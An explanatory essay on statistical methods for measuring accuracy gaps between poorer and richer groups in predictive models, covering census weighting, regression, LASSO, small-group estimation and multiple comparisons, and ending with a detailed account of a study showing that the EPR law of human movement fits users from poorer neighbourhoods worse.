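Regression gave the right answer in the example because the area had no effect on accuracy. But a model may be less accurate for everyone in a neighbourhood, for instance because phone reception there is bad. Suppose accuracy is 0.30 for all residents of the poorer area and 0.40 for all residents of the richer one. The model is then less accurate for poor people only because more of them live in the poorer area, and the true gap is 0.04. The weighted estimate is also 0.04, but regression gives 0.25.

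Poor people could also get slightly better predictions than their richer neighbours, perhaps because their routines are more regular. Suppose accuracy in the poorer area is 0.32 for poor residents and 0.30 for rich ones, and in the richer area 0.42 for poor residents and 0.40 for rich ones. The true gap is then only 0.02, and every method based on area averages exaggerates it. The table also includes the simplest method, which treats everyone in the poorer area as poor and everyone in the richer area as rich.

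| What affects accuracy | True gap | Weighted by census shares | Everyone labelled by area | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the person is poor | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Only the area | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The area, with poor people slightly ahead of their neighbours | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.092 | 0.23 |

Labelling people by the area they live in can greatly exaggerate a gap. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in another of the same size. One group makes up 70% of the first neighbourhood and 30% of the second, and the other group makes up the rest. The true difference in approval rates between the groups is 40 percentage points, but it appears to be 100 when everyone is assigned to the majority group in their neighbourhood.

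Very different situations can produce the same area averages, so a researcher needs outside knowledge to tell which row of the table applies. Elzayn and colleagues prove that if poor people do worse than their richer neighbours on average, and people of the same status also tend to do worse in poorer areas, the true gap is between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate. This range can be wide (0.016 to 0.10 in the first row) but is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. Applying this approach to county data, they estimated that 61% to 81% of American Democrats were vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 33% to 56% of Republicans. They checked their assumption on about one million individual records. A survey too small to measure an accuracy gap could still be large enough for a check like this.

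Napoli and colleagues use regression to relate each user's error to neighbourhood income, so their result is more vulnerable to area effects than to the shrinkage in the first row. It could partly reflect something about poorer neighbourhoods that affects all their residents, including the richer ones.

### The Texas audit

Kumar and colleagues used the weighted method in their audit of movement predictions for 4.9 million phone users in Texas. They measured race and ethnicity, not income, but their audit shows how census weighting works on a large real dataset.

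Kumar and colleagues inferred homes from night-time signals and matched them to postal areas, then repeated the analysis with counties. They made two assumptions. The users in each area are a random sample of its residents, and the model is equally accurate for every group within an area. The accuracy for a group is then

Σ (a × n × p) / Σ (n × p),

where the sums run over all areas, a is the average accuracy in an area, n is the number of users there and p is the group's share of the population in the census. Accuracy here means top-20 accuracy over one week.

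| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black | Sum of the gaps between all six pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By postal area | 0.390 | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.174 |
| By county | 0.383 | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.102 |

Kumar and colleagues use the sum in the last column as their overall measure of inequality. It is much larger than the gap between any two groups. The largest such gap, between white and Black users, is 5.5 percentage points by postal area and 3.2 by county.

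If the assumptions held for both postal areas and counties, the two rows would be the same. The gaps are probably smaller by county because counties are more mixed. White residents tend to live in the parts of a county where the model does better, and a county average hides this. The same could be true within postal areas, in which case the true gaps would total more than 0.174. They could also total less, if Black, Hispanic and Asian users get better predictions than their white neighbours.

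The assumption that users are a random sample is also doubtful. If the phone data include fewer of an area's Black residents than the census does, the method attributes some of the white users' results to Black users.

The audit does establish that the model's accuracy varies from place to place and that the groups live in different places. Accuracy was often higher in the suburbs of Dallas and Houston than in their centres, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the density of shops and other venues in city centres. A Black user in central Houston may therefore get worse predictions than a white user in the suburbs simply because there are more places nearby to choose from. Individual data would be needed to determine whether that user also gets worse predictions than a white neighbour.

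## How errors are compared across groups

Once each person has an error score and a measure of status, researchers can compare errors in two ways. They can sort people into groups and compare the groups' errors, or they can use error regression, which relates each person's error to several characteristics at once. The two methods can give very different figures for the same data even when both are correct.

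### Group averages

Suppose the average error is 0.42 among 400 poorer users and 0.34 among 400 richer ones, an accuracy gap of 0.08. Another sample of users would give a slightly different gap. For groups this large, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

gap ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is the standard deviation of the error in each group and n is the number of users. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.11, so chance is not a good explanation for the gap.

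In this formula, n has to be the number of people, not the number of records. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the errors that five speech recognition programs made on 4,282 recordings by 105 people. A program that misunderstands someone once will probably do so again. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they first averaged each speaker's errors, that evidence disappeared, but the separate effects remained. Datasets of phone locations hold millions of visits, so a researcher who counted visits instead of people would find almost any gap statistically significant.

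Even with people as the unit, a very large sample makes trivial gaps significant. With 40,000 users in each group, the margin in the example shrinks to about 0.003, so a gap of 0.004 would pass the test and matter to hardly anyone. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore want auditors to decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, and to declare a violation only when the data show that the true gap is larger. In a simplified version of their test, the auditor calculates a lower bound for the gap,

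lower bound = gap − 1.645 × standard error,

and compares it with the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05, the lower bound with 400 users per group is 0.057, which is a violation. With 200 users per group it is 0.047. A gap then almost certainly exists, but the auditor can't show that it is intolerable. Statistics can't supply the tolerance itself, which depends on what people use the model for.

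An average also doesn't show how errors are spread within a group. A gap of 0.08 could mean that predictions are slightly less accurate for every poorer user, or that they are much less accurate for a minority and as accurate for the rest as for anyone else.

The result can also depend on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) examined how well an algorithm recommended music and films to users of different ages. An earlier study had used irregular age bands, some with very few users. When Neophytou and colleagues regrouped the music data into bands with about the same number of users, they found that recommendation quality declined gradually with age, a pattern the earlier study had not shown.

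Income brackets can hide a pattern in the same way. Suppose a model has an error of 0.5 for the poorest tenth of users and 0.3 for everyone else. A researcher who splits users at the median income will find an average error of 0.34 in the lower half and 0.30 in the upper half. The gap of 0.04 is real, but it doesn't show that the whole difference comes from the poorest tenth, whose error is 0.20 higher than everyone else's.

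### The best- and worst-fitted tenths

Napoli and colleagues grouped phone users by model error instead of by income bracket. They ranked users by how badly the EPR model described them, then plotted the distribution of neighbourhood income for the top and bottom tenths. The neighbourhood incomes of the worst-described users were shifted towards lower values. Plotting the distributions also shows how much they overlap, which a pair of averages does not.

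Comparing only the best-fitted and worst-fitted tenths of users can make a weak relationship look strong, because it leaves out the 80% in the middle. Suppose the correlation between income and error is −0.2 and both follow a bell curve. The average income of the worst-fitted tenth is then 0.35 standard deviations below the mean, and that of the best-fitted tenth is 0.35 above. This difference of 0.7 standard deviations would stand out in a plot, but income would account for only 4% of the variation in error, the square of the correlation.

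The plot also shows how poor the badly described people are, which is easy to mistake for what most readers want to know, how badly the model describes poor people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are poor, and 40 of the 100 worst-fitted users are poor. Poor users then make up 40% of the worst-fitted group, twice their share of all users, but four in five poor users are outside that group.

### Reducing a gap to one number

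Researchers comparing more than two groups often want a single figure that covers them all. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists the measures used in research papers and fairness software, including the difference between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, and the largest deviation from the average. In their Texas audit, Kumar and colleagues instead summed the differences between all pairs of groups.

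The table shows several of these summaries for the audit's accuracies by postal area, which ranged from 0.335 for Black users to 0.390 for white users.

| Summary | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.055 | The groups in between, and the general level of accuracy |
| Ratio of best to worst accuracy | 1.16 | The general level of accuracy |
| Ratio of worst to best miss rate | 1.09 | The general level of accuracy |
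| Accuracy of the worst group | 0.335 | How much better the others do |
| Sum over all pairs | 0.174 | Which groups differ, and how large they are |

The ratio between two groups' results depends on whether the researcher counts correct or wrong predictions. White users get a correct prediction 16% more often than Black users, but Black users get a wrong one only 9% more often than white users. The two ratios can differ much more when a model is accurate. If a model is right for 99% of one group and 98% of another, the first group gets correct predictions about 1% more often, but the second gets wrong ones twice as often.

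Differences and ratios also improve when a model gets worse for the people whose outcomes it predicts most accurately. If accuracy in Texas fell to 0.335 for everyone, the difference and the sum would both drop to zero, but nobody would be better off. The accuracy of the group with the least accurate predictions would not change, so it is a useful check on the other figures.

The sum over all pairs is the hardest of these to interpret. For four groups, it equals three times the gap between best and worst, plus the gap between the middle two. In Texas, where Hispanic and Asian users are in the middle, that is 3 × 0.055 + 0.009 = 0.174, so nearly all of the total is the gap between white and Black users counted three times. Every pair has the same weight, although Asian residents are 5.6% of the Texas population and Hispanic residents are 39.8%. The sum also grows with the number of groups.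 If a researcher splits two groups with accuracies of 0.3 and 0.4 into identical halves, the sum rises from 0.1 to 0.4. A larger sum across five income groups than across two levels of education therefore doesn't show that a model is more unequal by income.

All these measures of a gap tend to exaggerate it when groups are small, because random variation makes even equally served groups look different. For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the effect:

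expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' scores.

In one simulation, a model has a true accuracy of 0.8 for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The sampling variance of each group's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst groups would typically be nearly 30 points apart by chance alone.

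The remedy is to subtract the average sampling variance from the observed variance. Researchers often calculate a confidence interval for the result using the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data at random and recalculates the figure each time. This resampling adds more random variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract that as well. In their simulation with equal groups, 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero more than 99% of the time with this second correction, and never without it.

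The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Its true positive rate seemed to vary clearly by race and by age before the correction, but afterward they could not rule out that the rate was the same for all groups. This is weak evidence that the model was fair, since the smallest age group was 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

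### Regression and controls

Poorer and richer people differ in many ways besides income. Error regression tries to separate these differences by including them all in one equation:

error = b₀ + b₁ × poor + b₂ × works shifts + … + remainder,

where "poor" and "works shifts" are 1 for people who fit the description and 0 for others. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients b that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. If "poor" is the only characteristic in the equation, b₁ is simply the accuracy gap. It can change a great deal when the researcher adds others, which are known as controls.

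Suppose a mobility model has an error of 0.5 for people who work shifts and 0.3 for everyone else, whatever their income. Among poor people 60% work shifts, and among rich people 20% do. The average errors are

poor: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

rich: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

A regression on income alone gives a coefficient of 0.08 for being poor. If the researcher adds shift work, the coefficient for being poor falls to zero and the one for shift work is 0.2. The gap between poor people and others is still 0.08, which equals the coefficient for shift work times the difference in how common shift work is in the two groups, 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2).

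The figure of 0.08 is the one to use when asking who bears the model's errors. If a city plans its night buses with this model, the plans will suit poor residents less well, even though the reason is their working hours. The coefficient of zero means that the model does no worse for a poor person than for a rich person with the same kind of job. This is useful to a developer, because it means that better handling of shift work would close the whole gap. A newspaper would be wrong to report the zero as "income makes no difference to accuracy", since the model is still less accurate for poor people, or to report the 0.08 as an effect of low income itself, since the gap comes from working hours.

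Pfohl and colleagues do something similar without a regression. They reweight the whole population to match one group on the control variable, then compare its average error with that group's. If the example has equal numbers of poor and rich people, three-quarters of the shift workers are poor and one-third of the others are. Weighting each person by the share of poor people in their work category produces a population in which 60% work shifts, as among the poor. Its average error is 0.42, the same as poor people's, so shift work explains the gap in the statistical sense. On American census data, they found that controlling for a model's inputs explained more of the differences between racial groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

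A gap that a control explains in this way may still be the developers' fault. Shift workers may be inherently hard to predict, since even the best possible model can be less accurate for some groups, or the developers may have built the model on daytime data and never checked how it did at night. The coefficient for being poor is zero in both cases. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their controlled comparisons can't distinguish a badly fitted model from an optimal one, and the same applies to controls in a regression.

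Some control variables are themselves consequences of poor service. Neophytou and colleagues found that heavy users of the music service got better recommendations, and that a smaller share of women and older listeners were heavy users. Controlling for usage could make age and gender seem to matter less than they do, because people who get bad recommendations may stop using the service, in which case their low usage is part of the harm. Neophytou and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which small differences in quality lead to differences in usage, and then to larger differences in quality. A regression on data from a single point in time can't show how much usage affects quality and how much quality affects usage.

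### LASSO

A researcher with hundreds of possible controls needs a way to choose among them. Napoli and colleagues had ten characteristics of each user's neighbourhood, such as income, education and car use, plus the share of the user's visits that went to each of 592 types of venue. With so many predictors, ordinary least squares will fit chance patterns in the data and has trouble separating the effects of correlated predictors.

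They used LASSO (the Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator), which adds a penalty for large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the error for person i and xᵢⱼ is that person's value for predictor j. The first part is the sum of squares from ordinary least squares. The second part is the penalty, and the number α sets its strength. If α is zero, the result is ordinary least squares, and if α is very large, every coefficient except the constant β₀ is zero.

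The penalty would be arbitrary if some predictors were in dollars and others in percentages, because a coefficient's size depends on the units. Researchers therefore standardise the variables first by converting them to z-scores. A standardised coefficient of −0.1 for income means that an income one standard deviation higher goes with an error 0.1 standard deviations lower, other predictors being equal. If the standard deviations are $30,000 for income and 0.1 for error, an extra $30,000 goes with an error 0.01 lower.

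Standardised coefficients depend on how varied the sample is. In a city where incomes are half as spread out, the same relationship between dollars and error would give a coefficient of about −0.05. So a larger income coefficient in one city than in another may only reflect greater income inequality in the first city.

With a single standardised predictor, LASSO moves the least-squares coefficient towards zero by α/(2n), where n is the number of people. A coefficient already closer to zero than that becomes exactly zero, which is how LASSO selects predictors. Because of this shrinkage, the remaining coefficients tend to understate the relationships they describe.

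LASSO results are harder to interpret when predictors are correlated. Suppose income and education have a correlation of 0.9, and their correlations with error are −0.30 for income and −0.28 for education. Ordinary least squares gives coefficients of −0.25 for income and −0.05 for education. With a penalty that would reduce a lone coefficient by 0.1, LASSO gives −0.20 for income and zero for education. If the two correlations with error were swapped, LASSO would give −0.20 for education and zero for income. A change that small could easily be chance in a study of a few hundred people. A zero from LASSO therefore doesn't show that a characteristic has no relationship with error, since a correlated predictor may have taken its place.

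Herlihy and colleagues did not interpret their LASSO coefficients because they varied too much for reliable inference. This serious concern probably applies less to the mobility study by Napoli and colleagues, which had 51,648 users in Boston alone and repeated the analysis in ten other metropolitan areas. Herlihy and colleagues fitted their regressions to a few dozen groups at most. In the mobility study, income was the strongest socioeconomic predictor overall.

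The income coefficient is harder to interpret with so many controls. It compares people from richer and poorer neighbourhoods who make the same share of their visits to offices, factories, sushi restaurants and several hundred other kinds of place. But income affects where people work and where they can afford to eat, so some of the controls may absorb part of the gap, as shift work did in the example.

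### Cross-validation and R²

Researchers usually choose α by cross-validation. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the people at random into ten parts, fit the regression to nine of them with a given α, and test how well it predicts the errors in the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been tested once, then choose the α with the best average result. Napoli and colleagues did this with three different random divisions. Cross-validation helps avoid a regression that fits only chance patterns, but because it selects α only by how well the regression predicts, it can't show whether income or education matters when both predict error equally well.

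R², the usual measure of how well a regression predicts, is here the share of the variance in error that the predictors together account for. It was 0.21 in Boston and ranged from 0.14 to 0.24 in the other metropolitan areas. The predictors include 592 types of venue and a control for the number of places each user visited, so the Boston figure does not mean that income alone explains 21% of the variance in error.

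In general, there isn't a single correct figure for the share of variance that income explains. In the example with income and education, R² is 9.0% for income alone, 7.8% for education alone, and 9.1% for the two together. Income therefore accounts for 9.0% of the variance if the researcher adds it first, but only 1.2% if education is already in the equation. The least misleading practice is to report R² with and without income, and to list the other predictors included.

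A gap between two groups can also be large enough to matter even when R² is low, because people's errors vary for many reasons and the gap may account for little of that variation. Among the 400 poorer and 400 richer users from the beginning of this section, errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, so a gap of 0.08 gives an R² of only about 4%.

### Tree models and partial dependence

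By default, least squares and LASSO fit a straight line to each predictor. If errors are high for very poor people and uniformly lower for everyone else, a straight line will fit the pattern badly. Decision trees avoid this by repeatedly splitting people into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is below $20,000 or whether they are over 65, then predicting the average error in each final group. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the remaining mistakes of the earlier ones. Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, to study which people's digital twins were more accurate. They predicted each participant's accuracy from 61 yes-or-no variables made from answers to 14 demographic questions.

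A sum of many trees has no coefficients to read, so researchers draw partial dependence plots. To find the point on the plot for an income of v, they pretend that everyone in the sample has this income, leave all their other characteristics alone, and average the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other characteristics of person i),

where f is the tree model's prediction. They repeat this for each income level. In the plots that Peng and colleagues drew, accuracy tended to rise with income and education.

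Like regression coefficients, these plots show adjusted differences rather than the gap between actual groups. In the shift-work example, a good tree model would predict an error of 0.5 for shift workers and 0.3 for others, regardless of income. If half the people are poor and half are rich, 40% of them work shifts, and the plot for income is flat at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. Peng and colleagues propose flat plots as a benchmark for future twins, as a sign that all groups are equally well represented. This benchmark is too easy to pass, because the plot in the example is flat even though the average error is 0.08 higher for poor people. Anyone who uses it should also publish the plain group averages.

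Partial dependence has two other weaknesses. It changes one characteristic and holds the others fixed, which produces unlikely cases, such as a full-time surgeon who earns $10,000 a year. The training data contain few or no such cases, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable. The plot also averages over everyone. If predictions improve with income in cities and worsen by the same amount in the countryside, the two trends can cancel out and leave a flat line.

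Neophytou and colleagues used a more transparent tree model, the explainable boosting machine, which gives each characteristic its own curve and adds the curves up. They also included the last digit of each user's ID number. The digit can't affect the quality of recommendations, so including it shows how much importance the method gives to pure noise. In their ranking for the music data, usage came first, but the digits 0 and 2 ranked above all three levels of national wealth. The ranking is therefore no evidence that the wealth of a listener's country mattered. Few studies of accuracy gaps include a check like this, although it takes almost no extra work.

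### Very small groups

The groups a researcher most wants to study may have very few people in the data. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were aged 80 or over, and only 6 of the 620 were Hispanic. When they divided the patients by race, age and gender, nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 people. Researchers usually leave out such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which may combine people who have little in common.

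Their alternative, structured regression, estimates each group's result partly from the results of related groups. Data about other women, other Hispanic patients and other old patients all contribute to the estimate for old Hispanic women. The method treats each group's observed score Z as a noisy measurement of its true score, which it models as

true score = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The features φ include indicators for race, age and gender, averages of medical characteristics such as the number of recent hospital visits, and an indicator for each specific group. The last of these allows a group to differ from what its race, age and gender would suggest. Herlihy and colleagues then choose the coefficients θ with a version of LASSO that minimises

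Σ (1/σ²) × (predicted score − Z)² + λ Σ |θ|,

where the first sum runs over the groups and σ² is the sampling variance of a group's score. Dividing by σ² gives less weight to small groups, whose scores are unreliable. If λ is zero, the method returns each group's own score. If λ is very large, it returns the same average for all of them. Cross-validation finds a value in between.

An older method, empirical Bayes, works on the same principle and is easier to calculate by hand:

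estimate = overall average + w × (group's score − overall average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of the true scores between groups. Suppose the overall accuracy is 0.80, true accuracies typically differ from it by 0.05, and the model is right for 3 of the 6 people in a group. With a variance of 0.16 per person, σ² is 0.16 / 6 = 0.027 and w is about 0.09. The estimate for the group is 0.77, not 0.50. If the model were right for 300 of 600 people, w would be 0.90 and the estimate 0.53.

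Herlihy and colleagues drew repeated samples from a larger set of patient records so they could compare the estimates with the true values. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes was about equally accurate, but they knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for it.

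These methods are more accurate overall, but they pull the estimates for unusual groups towards the average. If the model really is right for only half of the people in the group of six, an estimate of 0.77 hides a serious failure. This risk is acceptable when the aim is a reliable overall picture. When the aim is to find the few groups for which a model works badly, it would be better to treat the low raw score as a reason to collect more data.

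Herlihy and colleagues also test whether adding a set of features improves the fit. On the diabetes data, race, age and gender improved the fit for overall accuracy even after the researchers had included medical characteristics, so the medical characteristics did not fully explain the differences in accuracy. The researchers detected no differences in the share of high-risk patients whom the model missed, which they attribute to the small samples. They rightly do not conclude that the model missed high-risk patients equally often in every group.

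### Many comparisons

Dividing people into more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of finding at least one statistically significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Peng and colleagues, for example, required a p-value below 0.05/164 when they compared twins with humans on 164 outcomes. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that a researcher reports, known as the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

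k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × q,

and reports the first k gaps, where q is the share of false alarms that he or she will accept. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.013, with the rest above 0.06. With q = 0.05, the first three thresholds are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the researcher reports three gaps. Bonferroni would allow only the first.

Cherian and Candès (2023) argue in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that some disparity is unsurprising when many groups are compared, so an audit should aim to locate the serious disparities. They examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age in data on 6,781 people whom COMPAS had scored. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. They use a stricter standard to certify that a model works adequately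 for a group, with bounds that hold for all groups at once, because they consider a false assurance of fairness worse than a false flag.

Tang and colleagues emphasise the opposite risk, that an auditor formally accuses a developer of a violation that doesn't exist. They recommend strict tests for formal findings and more sensitive ones for early warnings. This seems the better approach, since a false alarm does much less harm when it leads an engineer to collect more data than when it leads to a fine.

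The choice of test also affects whether developers have a reason to gather more data. If an auditor must prove that a gap exists, a developer with little data on poor people will usually pass, because a gap is hard to prove with a small sample. Requiring the developer to prove that any gap is tolerable gives it a reason to gather more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports that fairness metrics built on hypothesis tests can create this incentive.

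No correction accounts for analyses that a researcher tried and didn't report. Three measures of error, three of status, three ways of dividing people into brackets and two sets of controls allow 54 versions of the same comparison, and some may show a gap by chance. Researchers can guard against this by publishing their plan in advance. Peng and colleagues did so for their 164 outcomes and basic measures of performance, but their analysis of which people had accurate twins was exploratory. Researchers can also repeat the analysis on new data, as Napoli and colleagues did across metropolitan areas. Repetition makes a chance result much less likely, but it can't reveal a flaw that all the areas share, such as using neighbourhood income in place of each person's own.

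## How a general law of human movement fits poorer people worse

Physicists who study human movement look for rules that hold for everyone. Napoli and colleagues looked for people whom one widely used rule describes badly, and found that they more often live in poorer neighbourhoods. They released the study in 2024 and published it in *PNAS Nexus* in August 2026. Napoli's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Socioeconomic patterns in human mobility and social networks*, describes the same work at greater length.

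### Exploring and returning

The rule is the Exploration and Preferential Return (EPR) model. *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility* (Song, Koren and colleagues, 2010) introduced it, using a year of phone records for 3 million people and two weeks of hourly locations for 1,000 others. Earlier models treated a person as a particle making random jumps. Such a particle would drift away from its starting point and visit each place it reached about equally often, whereas people go home every day and visit a few places far more than the rest.

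The EPR model has two main parts. The first concerns exploration. If a person has already visited S different places, the probability that the next visit is to a new one is

P(new) = ρ / S^γ,

where ρ (rho) is the person's own tendency to explore and γ (gamma) is the same for everyone. The probability falls as S grows, because someone who has already been to many places near home and work has fewer left to find. The second part concerns returns. A person who doesn't explore goes back to a known place, and the chance of choosing each place equals its share of past visits. A café that received 20% of someone's past visits will get 20% of the returns.

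The expected wait before a new place follows from the first part. For the wait to be exactly T visits, the person has to make T − 1 returns and then explore, which has a probability of (1 − P)^(T−1) × P. The average of this distribution is 1/P, so

expected wait = 1 / P(new) = S^γ / ρ.

A researcher can calculate ρ from a person's totals. The number of places grows by ρ / S^γ per visit on average, and adding this up over N visits gives S^(1+γ) = (1 + γ)ρN. Therefore

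ρ = S^(1+γ) / ((1 + γ) × N).

Napoli used γ = 0.22, an estimate from an earlier analysis of the same phone users, *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities*. Song and colleagues found 0.21. Suppose a user has made 500 visits to 50 different places. Then ρ = 50^1.22 / (1.22 × 500) = 118 / 610 = 0.194, and 50^0.22 = 2.36. The expected wait is 2.36 / 0.194, or about 12 visits, up from about 5 when the user had been to only one place and between 8 and 9 after ten.

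This user is unusually settled. In the earlier analysis, new places made up 43% of the average user's visits.

Substituting the formula for ρ into the one for the expected wait gives (1 + γ) × N / S, which is 1.22 × 10 = 12.2 for the same user. The model therefore calculates a person's average wait from that person's own record. It predicts long waits for someone who rarely goes anywhere new, and it is about right on average for almost everyone. It can still be badly wrong about how the visits to new places are spaced.

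### How visits divide among places

The model also predicts how much more often people go to their favourite places than to others. Under the return rule, a place's visits grow in proportion to the person's total. A place discovered on visit m will therefore have had about n/m visits by visit n. Because exploration slows down, a person discovers the k-th place at a visit number roughly proportional to k^(1+γ). The k-th most visited place should then receive a share of visits proportional to

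1 / k^(1+γ).

With γ = 0.22, the second most visited place gets 43% as many visits as the first, and the tenth gets 6%. Song and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.2 in their phone records, close to the 1.21 that their own γ implies. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of the field, gives the same relationship between the two exponents. When Song and colleagues changed the model so that people returned to all known places equally often, the pattern disappeared.

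Napoli's thesis gives the exponent as γ instead of 1 + γ, almost certainly by mistake. With an exponent of 0.22, people would go to their tenth most-visited place 60% as often as their first, which hardly anyone does. The description of the study's simulations uses 1 + γ, so the mistake probably did not affect the results.

### Two scores for each user

Napoli and colleagues gave every user two error scores, one for each of these predictions. The first, ε (epsilon), is the symmetric percentage error. For each place the user discovered, the difference between the actual and expected wait is divided by their sum, and ε is the average of the results.

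The table shows three users who each go to a new place once in every ten visits. The expected wait stays at 10 throughout to keep the arithmetic simple.

| How the user explores | Waits | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Like clockwork | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| At random, as in the model | Vary around 10 | About 0.37 |
| In a burst | 1, 1, 1, 1, 46 | 0.78 |

The third user tries four new places in a row and then keeps to familiar ones for weeks. All three users have the same average wait between new places, so the difference comes only from how those visits are spaced.

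The second score, η (eta), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual shares of visits to each of a user's places and the shares the model predicts. Napoli left out places that a user had visited only once, since the formula fits them badly. For a user with three remaining places, the model predicts shares of 59%, 25% and 15%. Actual shares of 60%, 25% and 15% give an η close to zero, while shares of 48%, 48% and 4% give an η of 0.15. The second pattern can occur when someone travels mostly between home and one workplace, because the second place then gets almost as many visits as the first, and the model predicts fewer than half as many.

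### A law of averages

The data covered October 2016 to March 2017 and came from Cuebiq, a company that collects phone locations from users who have opted in. Filters removed most of the phones, leaving 1.5 million users in 11 metropolitan areas, including 51,648 in and around Boston. Napoli and colleagues matched each stop lasting between five minutes and a day to a venue in Foursquare's directory of shops, offices and other places.

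When Napoli grouped Boston users by their tendency to explore, the average wait in each group rose with the number of places visited much as the formula predicts. The average division of visits among places also followed the predicted curve, but individual users were often far from both predictions.

Napoli and colleagues simulated a counterpart for each user to measure how much of that distance was due to chance. Chance accounted for part of the spread, especially in η, but the largest real errors were well beyond those in the simulations. This was true in all 11 metropolitan areas.

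The two scores also had a correlation of 0.75 in Boston and between 0.71 and 0.76 in the other areas, although one depends on the order of visits and the other only on their totals. This suggests that the model fails to capture something general about these people's lives. But part of the correlation may arise because both scores also tend to rise by chance when people explore less.

A law can hold for a population but not for its members. The EPR model borrows an older law that the lengths of people's trips follow a power law, in which very long trips are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Gonçalves (2026), in *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, tested this law on 2.1 billion movements by 4.4 million phone users. The long trips of single users did not follow a power law, but samples of the same size drawn from many users did, because they combined people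 with short and long ranges. Napoli's two scores do not use distances, so this is a separate failure of a supposedly universal law.

### Bursts and repeated returns

Napoli then looked for the habits that go with a bad fit, starting with bursts of exploration. The measure of burstiness depends on r, the standard deviation of a user's waits divided by their average. For a long record, it is approximately

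burstiness = (r − 1) / (r + 1).

Perfectly regular waits have no spread, so their burstiness is −1. Random waits score about 0, and the waits of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46 from the table score about 0.3. Among users with a similar tendency to explore, those with burstier waits had a higher ε.

Burstiness and ε are both calculated from the same list of waits, so this result is less informative than it looks. For a given average wait, a user can hardly have a very high ε unless their waits are uneven. The result describes what a bad fit looks like, but it doesn't explain why some people explore in bursts.

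The test of the return rule is more independent. Each time a user returned somewhere, Napoli recorded what share of past visits each known place had received, and which place the user chose. Under the model, places with half of the past visits should get half of the returns. Users who departed further from this rule tended to have a higher η, though the difference was small among frequent explorers.

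People can break the return rule by visiting the same place several times in a row. The model gives yesterday's choice no more weight than one from four months ago, but real people often go back to where they have just been. Napoli found that these runs of returns typically involved homes, workplaces, transport hubs and sports venues, while bursts of exploration were more common at museums, shops and coffee shops. This pattern looks like a working week spent between a few fixed places, followed by a day out.

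Song and colleagues, who invented the model, wrote that they wanted it to reproduce long-term patterns and that it does not capture the order of visits over short periods. ε therefore partly tests the model on something it was not meant to do. The η score is a fairer test, because how people divide their visits among places is one of the patterns the model was designed to explain.

Other researchers have found that the model understates how much people differ. *Returners and explorers dichotomy in human mobility* reports that it cannot reproduce the division between people who keep to a few places and people who range widely. *Switching exploration modes in human mobility* (2025) used data from millions of phones to show that people move differently within a cluster of nearby places than between clusters, and added a switch between the two kinds of movement to reproduce the pattern. Neither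 result concerns income, but both make it more believable that the errors Napoli found are real.

### Income and working life

Napoli and colleagues first compared the best-described tenth of users with the worst-described tenth. The worst-described users lived in neighbourhoods with lower incomes, fewer car commuters and a smaller share of white residents. The researchers then ran their LASSO regression on all users, once for each score.

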